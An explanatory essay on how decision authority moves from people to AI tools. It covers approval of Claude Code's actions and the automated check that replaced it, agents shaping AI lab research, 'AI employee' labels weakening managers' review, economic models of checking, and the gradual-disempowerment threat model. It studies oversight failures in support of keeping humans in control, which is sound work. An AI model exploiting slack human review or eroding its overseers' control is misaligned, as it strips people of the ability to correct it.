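Claude Code used to ask for permission before each action unless the user turned on automatic approval. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

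These numbers could mean that people gradually give up control as they get used to the agent. Anthropic favors the view that experienced users stop approving harmless steps and save their attention for moments when they need to step in. This view is consistent with Aghion and Tirole's model, in which a well-informed superior who seldom intervenes still has real authority. So the disagreement is about how much users know while the agent is working.

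Anthropic's June study gives the favorable reading some support. An expert's instruction set off about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice's, so the people who delegated most per instruction tended to know the most about the task. Users at an intermediate level or above reached a verified success in 28 to 33 percent of sessions, compared with 15 percent for novices. However, an AI model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and one sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user.

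The interruptions are weaker evidence of control than they seem. When Anthropic sorted 500,000 of them by cause, only 32 percent were to provide missing technical context or corrections. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user already had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they provide context or corrections in only about 3 percent of turns. Experienced users may also be unusual, because the study covered people who had signed up after September 19, 2025, and anyone who reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day.

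Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who give agents more autonomy compensate with closer checks or more safeguards. Those developers tended to approve more actions without close review. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67 percent of the other developers. Chance could explain that difference.

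Reviewing the code doesn't replace checking the actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished program. Developers on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone or halt operations, were more likely than others to approve six of the seven types of action without close review. These findings are based on self-reports from volunteers, recruited mainly through LinkedIn and a paid survey platform. The researchers discarded almost two thirds of the submissions, many because people had rushed through the questions.

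An agent can also affect when its user gets to make decisions. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and the gap widens on complex tasks. This helps if the agent stops at the right moments, but Anthropic says it may not. UnitedHealth's forecasting tool similarly affected the timing of decisions.

### When approval became automatic

Step-by-step approval was a poor safeguard by the time Anthropic stopped making it the default. Users approved 97 percent of permission requests, and a low override rate like this does not show whether they were reading the requests.

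To test how well people check permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. While they worked on code in a test environment, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the request came early in a session and about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more others. Real users may do better because their own projects are at risk. But they also see many requests in a row, and the decline within a session suggests that people check each request less carefully when they are asked to approve more of them.

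The automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. On August 14, it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, while enterprise customers at first had to opt in. The check allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks those it classifies as risky. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

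People who were approving nearly everything lost little real authority. But Anthropic, which built the check and chose the default, now largely decides which actions need a person's attention. Users can switch back and administrators can add their own rules, so both keep the formal right to decide. Anthropic compared its own product with human reviewers and has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without interruption, so there is good reason for someone else to repeat the test.

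### Who chooses the research question

OpenAI has published two accounts of how its own researchers use agents. One of them, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), estimates the share of delegated tasks that agents completed without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that success also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

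These are percentages of the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and The Rundown AI points out that the mix of tasks changed. Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring, where agents succeed 79 percent of the time, and code for running models, where they succeed 25 percent of the time. If monitoring grows from 30 to 60 percent of the delegated tasks, the overall success rate rises from 41 to 57 percent even though the agents haven't improved. Some of the real increase may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

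A success rate also doesn't show who chooses the direction of research. Agents could complete every task unaided while people picked all the tasks, or they could fail at half of them while their suggestions determined what the lab tried next. OpenAI's September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), addresses this more directly, reporting that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system. Very little of the text that agents produced was high-level planning. But the amount of text is a poor measure of influence, because one sentence proposing an experiment can redirect weeks of work, while an agent that monitors training runs may fill pages.

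The interviews for the November report suggest that agents are beginning to contribute ideas. Researchers said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the researchers' advantage in ideas would last. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still describes humans as central to AI development.

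University scientists also get ideas from AI. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked ChatGPT to propose what to investigate when they were exploring possible directions, but when developing a specific research question, they typically supplied the question or idea themselves and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. So a scientist can write her own research question after AI has influenced which topics she considered.

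The number of agents each person supervises may matter as much as the agents' ideas. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and for more than two thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once. This is overload in Aghion and Tirole's sense, although the researchers were still supervising. According to the September report, over the previous six months more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

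The 3.1 agent workdays in OpenAI's report measure how long the agents ran, not the value of their work. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the agents as producing more than three days of research output for each human workday, which confuses running time with results.

### An "AI employee" on the organization chart

Some companies now give AI agents a job title and a place on the organization chart. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 23 percent said their organization listed AI agents on its organization chart or workflow chart. That figure is a share of managers, not firms, and the practice was most common at large firms, which employ many managers.

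The researchers illustrate the idea with an invented AI employee called Heath Ledger, who handles a company's invoices. The agent matches each invoice to an order, summarizes any discrepancies and recommends whether to pay. It cannot pay until a human manager approves, but the manager sees the case as the agent summarized it.

An experiment with 813 of the managers tested whether such a title affects how well people check work. The managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. Everyone in the same field received the same documents, but the introduction attributed them to an AI tool that the manager had used, an AI employee called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex.

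Wiles and colleagues scored the reviews with F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines recall (the share of errors a manager caught) with precision (the share of flagged items that really were errors):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Across all managers, the labels made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes. They did have effects among managers whose organizations already had agents on a chart.

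| Managers with agents on a chart | Average with "AI tool" label | Change with "AI employee" label | Change with human label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F1 score for finding errors | 0.44 | −0.07 | +0.05 |
| Asked for further review when this could cost them money | 50% | +22 points | −14 points |
| Share of responsibility assigned to themselves | 51% | −9 points | +6 points |
| Share of responsibility assigned to the AI system | 19% | +8 points | −20 points |

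When these managers thought an AI employee had written the documents, they checked them less well, took less responsibility and more often asked for another review. Labeling the documents as a human's work had no such effects, so the managers were not simply treating ALEX-3 like a human subordinate. They passed some of the blame to software, which no employer can discipline, in a reversal of Elish's moral crumple zone. One manager said of an AI mistake in an interview for the study that "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology."

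The result needs replication before companies rely on it. If 23 percent of the managers in the experiment had agents on a chart, as in the survey, only about 60 such managers saw each label. The article, a preliminary draft, says the human label had almost no effect on requests for review, but it estimates a 14-point drop for this subgroup. The descriptions also differed in more than the job title. Finance managers read that they had "recently started using" the AI tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months. Some may have checked ALEX-3's work less closely because it seemed to have a track record.

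If the effect is real, a company can weaken its managers' control by changing an agent's title, without changing the software or anyone's right to approve its work. Wiles and colleagues recommend naming a person responsible for each agent and setting standards for review, so that managers cannot ask someone else to check the work instead of checking it themselves.

### Few people have watched agents at work

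Most of the evidence on agents comes from surveys and from the usage logs of companies that sell them. The logs cover millions of interactions and record exactly when someone clicked "approve", but not whether that person had read the command, what she told her manager afterward, or whether her team ever used the code.

The workplace studies are smaller than Barley's in the two hospitals or Waardenburg's in the Dutch police. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, 2025) combined 13 field observations with 99 survey responses. The experienced developers it studied kept control of software design because they cared about quality, and they preferred working with agents to delegating tasks completely. Less experienced developers might behave differently, and so might the same developers with the more capable agents of 2026.

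*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), which followed professional engineers over time, describes such long-term evidence as largely missing. The engineers reported that their work had shifted modestly toward checking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to permit, cites earlier research in which developers wanted clear limits on AI's authority and human control over important decisions. Developers may not act on these preferences when they are busy. About half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they sometimes worked without an agent to understand a problem deeply or practice a skill, which could protect them from the deskilling that some clinicians described. A researcher would have to observe them for months to learn whether they still do this when a deadline is close.

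Long studies also have trouble keeping up with the products. In February 2026, Anthropic published its findings on how people approve Claude Code's actions, and by August it had changed the default those people were responding to. A researcher who spent two years with a team of programmers, as Pachidi did with the telecom company's sales staff, would probably see the routine change several times.

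## What the cases share and where they differ

Anthropic changed the default for its coding agent on a known date, and users could see that an automated check had taken over most approvals. In most of the other organizations, real authority moved without an announcement.

| Case | Nominal decision-maker | Who gained real authority | Mechanism | Did the formal rules change? | Strength of the evidence |
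| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CT scanners | Radiologists | Technologists, alone at one hospital and jointly with radiologists at the other | Inexperienced radiologists avoided the scanning room at one hospital | No | Strong on how it happened, from long observation of two departments |
| Telecom sales | Account managers for sales calls, senior management for the rollout | Data scientists | Staff faked their use of the models, and the data scientists hid it | Yes, at the end | Good on the pretense, weak on whether it caused the job losses |
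| Dutch police | Police managers | Intelligence officers | The officers filtered the predictions, then replaced them | Only the officers' job description | Strong, but for one station |
| Diagnostic AI | Doctors | Nobody where doctors ignored the tool or checked it carefully; partly the vendor in radiation planning | Loss of practice | No | Mixed: self-reports of lost skill and conflicting colonoscopy studies |
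| Automated lending | The bank's managers, though customers may think it is the consultant | The software's supplier | The software decides, and the managers cannot judge its criteria | Yes, from the start | Good, but almost certainly from a single bank |
| Risk scores in public agencies | Police officers, job center clerks and child welfare workers | Officials and developers who set the questions and cut-offs, less so in Allegheny County | Lack of time, or extra work after an override | Yes, but officials kept a right to overrule | Strong for Allegheny, weak for Spain and Poland |
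| Insurance claims | Medical directors | Managers who chose the list of tests and, reportedly, the targets | Seconds per claim at Cigna, reported penalties at UnitedHealthcare | No | Internal records for Cigna; UnitedHealthcare disputes the main claims |
| Coding agents | Programmers and researchers | The agent for many design choices, and the company that sets its defaults | More output than anyone can read | Only the default settings | Large datasets, mostly from companies that sell the agents |

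Most of the authority that moved went to other people, but some went to patterns that nobody chose. This happened mainly in radiation planning and coding, where the software drafts the work instead of sorting or scoring cases. These systems are among the newest, so the older cases may understate how much authority can end up with no one.

Authority moved down the ranks in the CT units, up to managers at the insurers, and out to a supplier at the German bank. *Strategic automation and decision making authority*, an economic model of firms that automate some of their divisions, predicts only the upward movement, because firms in the model centralize more decisions as automation becomes more available.

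A formal change caused the shift at the bank, whereas at the telecom company the formal change came last and confirmed a shift already under way. *AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025) suggests why a formal change may be unnecessary. In its model of an AI that sets a company's strategy, formal control becomes less valuable as the AI becomes more credible, because people follow a credible strategist anyway. Gans calls the paper a thought experiment, but human advisers can have the same kind of influence. Dutch police managers followed the intelligence officers' slides even though nobody had ordered them to.

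The number of cases here doesn't show how common these patterns are, because researchers tend to write about workplaces where something changed, and journalists about those where something went wrong.

### Why people check a better adviser less

Overload and urgency weaken checking by making it more expensive. In Aghion and Tirole's model, checking can also decline simply because the adviser gets better. Their equations use five quantities:

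- **E** is the probability that the superior learns the facts for herself. She raises it by putting in more effort.
- **e** is the probability that the adviser learns the facts.
- **B** is what the superior's favorite project is worth to her.
- **α** (alpha) is the fraction of B that she gets, on average, from the adviser's favorite project. In a simple version of the model, it is the probability that both have the same favorite.
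- **k** measures how costly checking is. With a quadratic cost, reaching probability E costs her kE²/2, so each further bit of certainty costs more than the last.

If the superior learns the facts, she gets B. If she does not, she accepts whatever an informed adviser proposes and gets αeB on average. Learning the facts therefore gains her (1 − αe)B. She keeps investigating until the cost of a little more certainty, kE, equals that gain, which gives

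E = (1 − αe)B / k

The adviser has real authority when he knows the facts and she does not, which happens with probability (1 − E)e. In the following examples, B/k is 1 and α is 0.9. The last column subtracts the cost of her checking.

| Adviser learns the facts (e) | Superior learns the facts (E) | Adviser has real authority | Superior's net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.60 B |
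| 0.75 | 0.325 | 0.51 | 0.73 B |
| 0.95 | 0.145 | 0.81 | 0.87 B |

Between the first row and the last, the adviser's real authority rises from about 23 to 81 percent of decisions. If the superior had kept checking as much as before, it would have risen only to 43 percent. Nearly two thirds of the increase therefore comes from the superior checking less, and the rest from the adviser knowing more.

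She has good reason to check less often. Her net benefit rises from 0.60 to 0.87 of B, and she would be worse off if she kept checking at the old rate. Real authority can move to an adviser even when everyone behaves sensibly and is pleased with the result.

A human adviser who expects less checking also works harder, which raises e and lowers E further. For an AI tool, e changes only when someone improves the tool.

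### What the model assumes about an AI's aims

An AI system can fit the model without having desires of its own. For a hiring tool that predicts how long people will stay in a job, α measures how closely that target matches what the manager wants from a new employee. But the model makes three assumptions about α and the adviser that may not hold for AI.

In the model, the superior knows α, and α stays the same as the adviser becomes better informed. Suppose instead that she believes α is 0.9 when it is really 0.5, and the adviser's e is 0.95. She checks only 14.5 percent of the time, and her net benefit is 0.54 of B instead of the 0.87 she expects. That is less than she got from the much weaker adviser in the table's first row, whose aims were closer to hers. She may also be slow to discover the mistake, because she rarely checks decisions herself.

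The adviser's favorite project is also never worse for the superior than doing nothing. If an AI system's proposals could occasionally cause a disaster, accepting them unchecked might no longer be the superior's best choice, even if they were good on average.

The last assumption is that an adviser who has learned nothing admits it, because a project picked at random could hurt him too. Scoring software, however, usually produces a score for every case, even when it has little information. Suppose such software makes 100 recommendations, and the superior checks as often as the table shows. With e at 0.50, 50 recommendations are guesses, and she catches 55 percent of them and misses about 22. With e at 0.95, only five are guesses, and she catches 14.5 percent of them and misses about four. A low catch rate can therefore accompany a safer process, at least while the tool works as well as she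 thinks.

### How well the formula fits the cases

In few of the eight cases is there evidence that a better adviser weakened a supervisor's checking. The clearest example is radiation planning, where the software's good drafts led at least one dosimetrist to make fewer of her own. More often, checking became harder. Radiologists would have had to learn in front of their subordinates, police managers received advice without its sources, and programmers have more code to read than they have time for.

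When checking becomes harder, authority can move to an adviser who is no better than before. If k doubles while e stays at 0.50, E falls from 0.55 to 0.275 and the adviser's real authority rises from 23 to 36 percent. Deskilling raises k gradually. A good tool can therefore reduce checking first by making it less worthwhile and later, through deskilling, by making it harder.

An adviser could help his superior become better informed by sharing what he knows about the options, but in the model a well-informed adviser has little reason to do so. Let β (beta) be the fraction of his own benefit that he would get from the superior's favorite project. He gains from making her better informed only if β is greater than e. An adviser with an e of 0.95 would share background information only if he liked her favorite project almost as much as his own. Software has no motive to withhold information,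 but its supplier may. The supplier of the German bank's loan software kept its algorithms from the bank's managers, though perhaps only to protect trade secrets.

In the model, an informed superior always gets her way, so the formula does not cover a reviewer who knows better but fears the consequences of saying so. UnitedHealthcare's care coordinators may have been in that position, if the reported targets were real.

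Coding agents come closest to another arrangement that Aghion and Tirole describe, contingent delegation. The subordinate starts work without asking, and the superior can stop or reverse it later, but does so only if the mistake would do more harm than undoing it. A programmer who lets an agent run and then reviews the result is in the superior's position. Undoing a recent change is easy, but undoing a design that months of later code depend on is hard, so the programmer's right to reverse the agent's choices becomes less useful as the project grows.

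### When a more accurate AI leaves an organization worse off

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the superior does her own checking and never loses from having a better adviser. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) argue that an organization may lose from having a better adviser if it pays employees to do the checking.

Their version of the model has an organization, an employee and an AI. The AI learns the facts with probability q at no extra cost, and when it does, it finds the project the organization likes best. The employee has to put in effort to learn them, succeeds with probability h, and prefers a project worth only α times as much to the organization. The organization chooses who has the final say.

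If the AI has the final say, the employee's effort matters only when the AI has learned nothing. This happens less often as the AI improves, so the employee is tempted to stop making an effort. Giving the employee the final say encourages more effort, but the employee can still fall back on the AI and so tries less hard as it improves.

In the paper's numerical example, h equals 1 − q when the AI has the final say. The organization's payoff is then

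[q + α(1 − q)²] B

Here the AI contributes q, and the employee contributes α(1 − q)² when the AI fails. A slightly better AI reduces the payoff whenever q is below 1 − 1/(2α), and the organization is better off without AI until q reaches 2 − 1/α. With α at 0.9, these thresholds are about 0.44 and 0.89. An AI that learns the facts 44 percent of the time lowers the payoff from 0.90B to 0.72B. Giving the employee the final say does not solve the problem, because the AI must then reach a q of 0.90 to be worth having.

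These thresholds are so high because setting h equal to 1 − q assumes that an employee without AI always learns the facts. If an unaided employee instead learns them 60 percent of the time, h is 0.6(1 − q). The two thresholds then fall to about 0.07 and 0.15, and nearly any working AI is an improvement.

Their general result is more robust than the example. A better AI can harm an organization only if its employees want roughly what it wants and also cut their effort sharply when the AI improves. An organization loses little when employees who care little about its goals stop trying.

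Athey and colleagues reach the odd conclusion that an organization might choose an AI less reliable than the best available, or one biased toward options its employees dislike, so that employees work harder to avoid having to accept its recommendations. Few managers would knowingly buy a worse tool, but a hospital that makes its staff plan some treatments by hand also gives up some of the software's benefit to keep them alert.

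None of the eight cases tests this theory directly. That would require comparing how closely the same people check a weaker and a stronger version of one tool, and measuring whether their organization does better or worse as a result.

### When people overrule a tool and do worse

Before trying to preserve human authority, an organization should find out whether its people use it well. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 companies that hired for a low-skilled service job with high turnover. The median worker stayed 99 days, although the companies paid for training that often took several weeks. The companies introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they preferred.

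After a location introduced the test, new hires stayed about 25 percent longer. The researchers then studied what happened when the 445 managers made exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job. They calculated an exception rate by counting these pairs and dividing by the largest number possible. For example, a manager who hires one green and one yellow applicant from a pool of three greens and two yellows makes two exceptions, because two greens were passed over for one yellow. Hiring both yellows would have made six, so the manager's exception rate is two out of six, or 33 percent. The average rate was 22 percent.

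Workers hired by managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher left 6 to 7 percent sooner. This suggests that managers did not make exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, since such exceptions should have led to better hires. Some workers with better ratings were initially passed over but hired later by the same company. Among them, green-rated workers stayed about 14 percent longer than the red-rated workers chosen ahead of them. They stayed only 4 percent longer than the yellow-rated workers chosen ahead of them, a difference that could have been due to chance.

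The companies had not assigned managers to make more or fewer exceptions, so other differences between managers could explain part of the result. The data also left out job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would seem to have overruled the test. The result held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at pools with enough green applicants to fill every job. They also found no sign that managers were trading longer tenure for higher productivity. But they warn that managers' judgment may be more valuable in skilled jobs or teamwork.

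Restaurant inspectors also failed to use some of the information that algorithms could have provided. *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) evaluates a pilot in an American city's inspections department. An earlier draft (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022) describes how the pilot worked. Inspectors first listed the restaurants they planned to visit. One algorithm ranked restaurants by their average number of past violations, and a more complex one also used data from the review site Yelp. The city mixed the top choices from the inspectors and both algorithms in random order and asked inspectors to work down the list.

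Restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked highly averaged 6.8 violation points. Those that either algorithm had picked alone averaged about five points more, equivalent to one more violation in the most serious category. The complex algorithm did no better than the simple average. But inspectors were only half as likely to visit the algorithms' choices as their own. When they departed from the list, they did not noticeably shorten their travel, reduce the backlog of overdue inspections or target more serious violations. The city had not told them that the additional names came from algorithms, so a dislike of algorithms is unlikely to explain their choices.

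The size of the advantage is uncertain, because inspectors visited only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on their lists and chose which ones. If they visited the algorithms' choices mainly when they also had doubts about the restaurant, the algorithms would look better than they were. Glaeser and colleagues checked for this and found little evidence that it could explain the whole difference.

An average can also hide people who overrule well. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail decisions, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10 percent were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. These results support Green's view that people are mostly poor overseers of algorithms, but a court that banned all overrides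 would lose the better decisions of that 10 percent.

These studies make a good case for letting some decision authority shift, especially in repetitive decisions whose outcomes the organization can measure. The child welfare workers in Allegheny County, who also had callers' accounts to go on, are evidence against doing so. The hiring managers had interviews, but the interviews seem to have misled them at least as often as they helped.

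Limiting overrides also gives more power to whoever chooses what a tool predicts. The hiring test favored people likely to stay, and the restaurant algorithms prioritized restaurants with many violations. A manager or inspector who cares about something else can judge it correctly and still score badly on the organization's measure.

### How Wikipedia's editors kept a say over a bot

Wikipedia volunteers won some control over a tool that could overrule them. ClueBot, introduced in 2010, automatically removed edits it identified as vandalism. *The rise of the bot boss*, from the University of Colorado Boulder, describes a study, published in January 2026, of several weeks of public debate over whether Wikipedia should approve the bot. At the time, the bot caught about 70 percent of vandalism.

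Contributors objected to a bot judging their work. They could not change it themselves, but they could appeal to the committee that decided what bots were allowed to do, and the committee could tell the developers to adjust it. The developers refined the bot's rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge its decisions. Error rates later fell. Jason Thatcher, one of the researchers, described the process as a "bot-human-bot negotiation".

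The editors did not regain every decision, because the bot still removed edits first and left people to object afterward. Bots can also influence what people work on. Qiu, Li and colleagues found in *Collaboration Patterns Between Humans and Bots in an Online Knowledge Community* that bots in 200 Wikipedia articles sometimes started a sequence of work and guided its course much as human editors did.

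Wikipedia's editors had some advantages that are rare in a workplace. They could see when the bot had reversed an edit, whereas a manager who receives a shortlist cannot see who is missing from it. They argued in public before the bot became part of the routine, and as volunteers they did not risk their pay by complaining. Their complaints also reached people who could change the software. The Dutch intelligence officers, by contrast, could only report flaws to data scientists who dismissed their reports.

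Employees can sometimes gain similar influence. For *Local Adaptation Without Work Intensification*, Kellogg spent a year and a half observing an American medical center as it introduced digital tools that did not use AI. Doctors used the tools in ways that gave medical assistants more work and less control over it. The assistants attended meetings about these changes but did not speak up. Their position improved only after a central group drawn from different occupations began comparing local trials and revising both the routines and the technology. The assistants had no formal job protections, so having an ally with some power seems to have mattered more than being invited to the meetings.

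Job security can also help people speak up. Kellogg cites earlier research on the health care company Kaiser Permanente, which introduced electronic health records under an agreement with its unions. Union representatives sat on local teams, and an employment guarantee let workers suggest improvements without fear of losing their jobs as a result. The telecom company's account managers had good reason to fear losing their jobs, which may help explain why they pretended instead of objecting.

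Managers who approve AI tools may have as much to lose as the people who use them. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Manager's AI Dilemma* summarizes a 2026 paper by Das Narayandas and Shunyuan Zhang on technologies that improve a company's results but reduce the authority of the manager who has to approve them. They recommend giving these managers override rights and redefining their jobs around harder judgments. They warn that override rights alone will not preserve a sense of purpose if the AI does the core work. Override rights also will not preserve much real authority unless managers have time to investigate, access to evidence that the tool has not filtered, and enough practice to recognize a bad recommendation.

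## How far the cases support the worry about gradual disempowerment

A manager without the time, evidence or practice to recognize a bad recommendation has lost influence over one kind of decision. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that similar losses could spread through the economy, culture and government until people can no longer steer any of them. For this to happen, companies, governments and individuals would only have to keep choosing whatever works best for them at the time.

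### The argument in six steps

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. People steer institutions on purpose when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but institutions also depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. A government that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend rights.
2. AI reduces that need. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and workers moved on to others, but AI could compete with people at nearly all mental work.
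3. Competition rewards the replacement. A company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that does not, and states face similar pressure from their rivals.
4. AI follows an institution's existing incentives more effectively, including those that already harm people.
5. Losses in one area cause losses in others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier.
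6. People end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and they cannot recover.

Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the claim about dependence with "rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and can be less attentive to their citizens as a result. A government that taxed AI profits instead of wages might also become less attentive. Markets depend on people too. For over a century, about 60 percent of US GDP has gone to labor, and wages give most people their influence over what companies produce.

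### What the workplace cases add

The eight cases bear on some of these steps much more than on others.

| Step | Evidence from the cases | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Institutions serve people because they need them | Staff gained influence when colleagues needed their knowledge, as in Suburban's CT unit | Some, but only inside organizations |
| AI reduces the need | The German bank no longer needed qualified loan consultants, but the Dutch police needed staff to interpret their model | Mixed |
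| Competition rewards the replacement | Online banks' faster, cheaper loans pushed the German bank to automate | Good, for one bank |
| AI follows harmful incentives more effectively | Cigna's list of tests made small claims cheap to refuse | Some, though the software was not AI |
| Losses in one area cause losses in others | None of the studies traced such an effect, and courts and regulators restrained several systems | None |
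| People cannot recover | Poland and the Dutch police withdrew their systems | Two cases against |

The cases best support the steps' assumption that people would let the replacement happen. Nobody at the hospital with the radiation-planning software or at the Dutch police station had to agree to hand over control, which people might be expected to refuse. A dosimetrist drafted fewer plans of her own, and police managers asked for shorter advice. These changes were convenient and didn't look like transfers of authority.

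Competition explains less than the argument suggests. The telecom company and the Dutch police both adopted prediction models without establishing that they worked. Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, warns in a follow-up post, *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (2025), that dealing with competition would not fully solve the problem, because some patterns in society gain influence without it. But an organization can more easily give up a tool that never brought it much advantage, as the Dutch police eventually did.

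### Losses that people could still reverse

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of possible routes to catastrophe, counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it, so depending on AI is not enough. None of the eight cases comes close to that standard. Urban's radiologists took back control of the CT scanner after about two weeks. The German bank would have more trouble taking back its loan decisions because its newer staff never learned to judge a loan, but it could still train them or hire people who know how.

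The level at which people lose control also matters. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. They point out that people can lose it at a lower level and keep it at a higher one. Police managers had little control over which hotspots their intelligence officers showed them, but the national police could still scrap the system.

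On this definition, people can also lose control without any AI gaining it. Senior managers at the telecom company could set goals and act on them, but they received misleading reports about whether the models worked. Chin and colleagues would call this a failure of sensing, one of the functions that control requires.

When a technologist takes over decisions from a radiologist, the radiologist loses influence but humanity does not. Radiation planning and coding are more relevant to the worry because some of the authority there ended up with no one. However, people could still switch the software off.

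### Whether people would fight back

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, people lose their influence with hardly any organized opposition. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, considers this implausible. Jedlička argues that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, unions in creative industries have gone on strike over AI. Jedlička expects conflict between people who live off AI and people it displaces, with different outcomes in the United States, China and the European Union. The mere expectation of very powerful AI could provoke a reaction strong enough to redirect its development, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

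Several of the workplace cases fit this prediction. Drivers took Uber to court, Polish campaigners fought the profiling of the unemployed, and Wikipedia's editors won changes to a bot. All of them could see what the software was doing to them or to others. The telecom company's account managers resisted in secret, which made the models look successful. Job applicants cannot resist a filter they know nothing about. Mass layoffs would be visible, so Jedlička may well be right to expect a fight over jobs, but a gradual change in who determines a decision is much easier to miss.

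Kulveit and colleagues do consider restraining forces, so the charge that they ignore them is not entirely fair. They ask whether the state, the economy and culture could keep one another in check, and answer that a remedy in one area may only shift the burden to another. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, those people come to depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. They also argue that countries that hold back could fall behind others.

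"Gradual Disempowerment" deals with revolt only briefly, suggesting that a government with advanced AI could predict unrest and shut it down. Jedlička's historical examples do not refute its argument. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, so these episodes are better evidence that people resist than that they succeed. Jedlička also accepts that events could follow a gradual scenario for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted it.

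### How well institutions serve people now

The argument assumes that today's institutions are "fairly aligned" with what people want. Kulveit and colleagues say they do not mean that institutions satisfy everyone or are just, but they give no measure of how closely institutions match what people want. Anyone who thinks that governments and companies already serve mainly a wealthy minority will find this assumption weak.

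Several organizations in the eight cases served people poorly or unevenly without AI. Medicare Advantage insurers gained from spending less on care whether or not they used software to predict recovery times. The German bank's consultants sometimes approved loans because they liked a customer. If institutions already neglect people, people have less to lose from AI, and some automated decisions may be improvements. But people would also start with less power to correct an institution that got worse, which could make the later steps of the argument more likely.

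It also makes a decline harder to measure. A researcher who studies a company only after it has adopted AI may mistake an old problem for a new one. Barley could avoid this because he saw both hospitals before their CT scanners arrived.

### Growth, incentives and AI helpers

Douglas's post lists readers' most prominent counterarguments without trying to answer them. One is that the economy may grow faster than people's share of it shrinks. If people now receive all of an income of 100 and later receive 20 percent of an income of 1,000, their income doubles to 200, but they direct only a fifth of the economy's resources instead of all of them.

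Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They fear it could become absolute if AI systems compete with people for land, energy and raw materials. In the example, if the price of necessities tripled, people's doubled income would buy a third less of them than before. People would also need to keep their claim to the 20 percent, and Douglas does not expect property rights to hold by default.

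Another counterargument is that the problem needs no special effort now because people will naturally have reasons to solve it. The Dutch police did drop a system of doubtful value, but only after about ten years. People have a reason to fix a loss of influence once they notice it and it harms them, but a hospital whose staff have lost skills may see no harm until the software fails.

Other readers expect technology to strengthen citizens against governments, or think that the main remedy is more democracy. Many hope that AI itself will help. In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggests giving everyone an AI representative that is loyal to them and as capable as anyone else's. It could invest their money competitively and warn them when voters were losing control of a democracy. He thinks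 that giving people these representatives before they lost their power would resolve most of the problem. To make this feasible, he would require AI companies to let outside groups customize their models.

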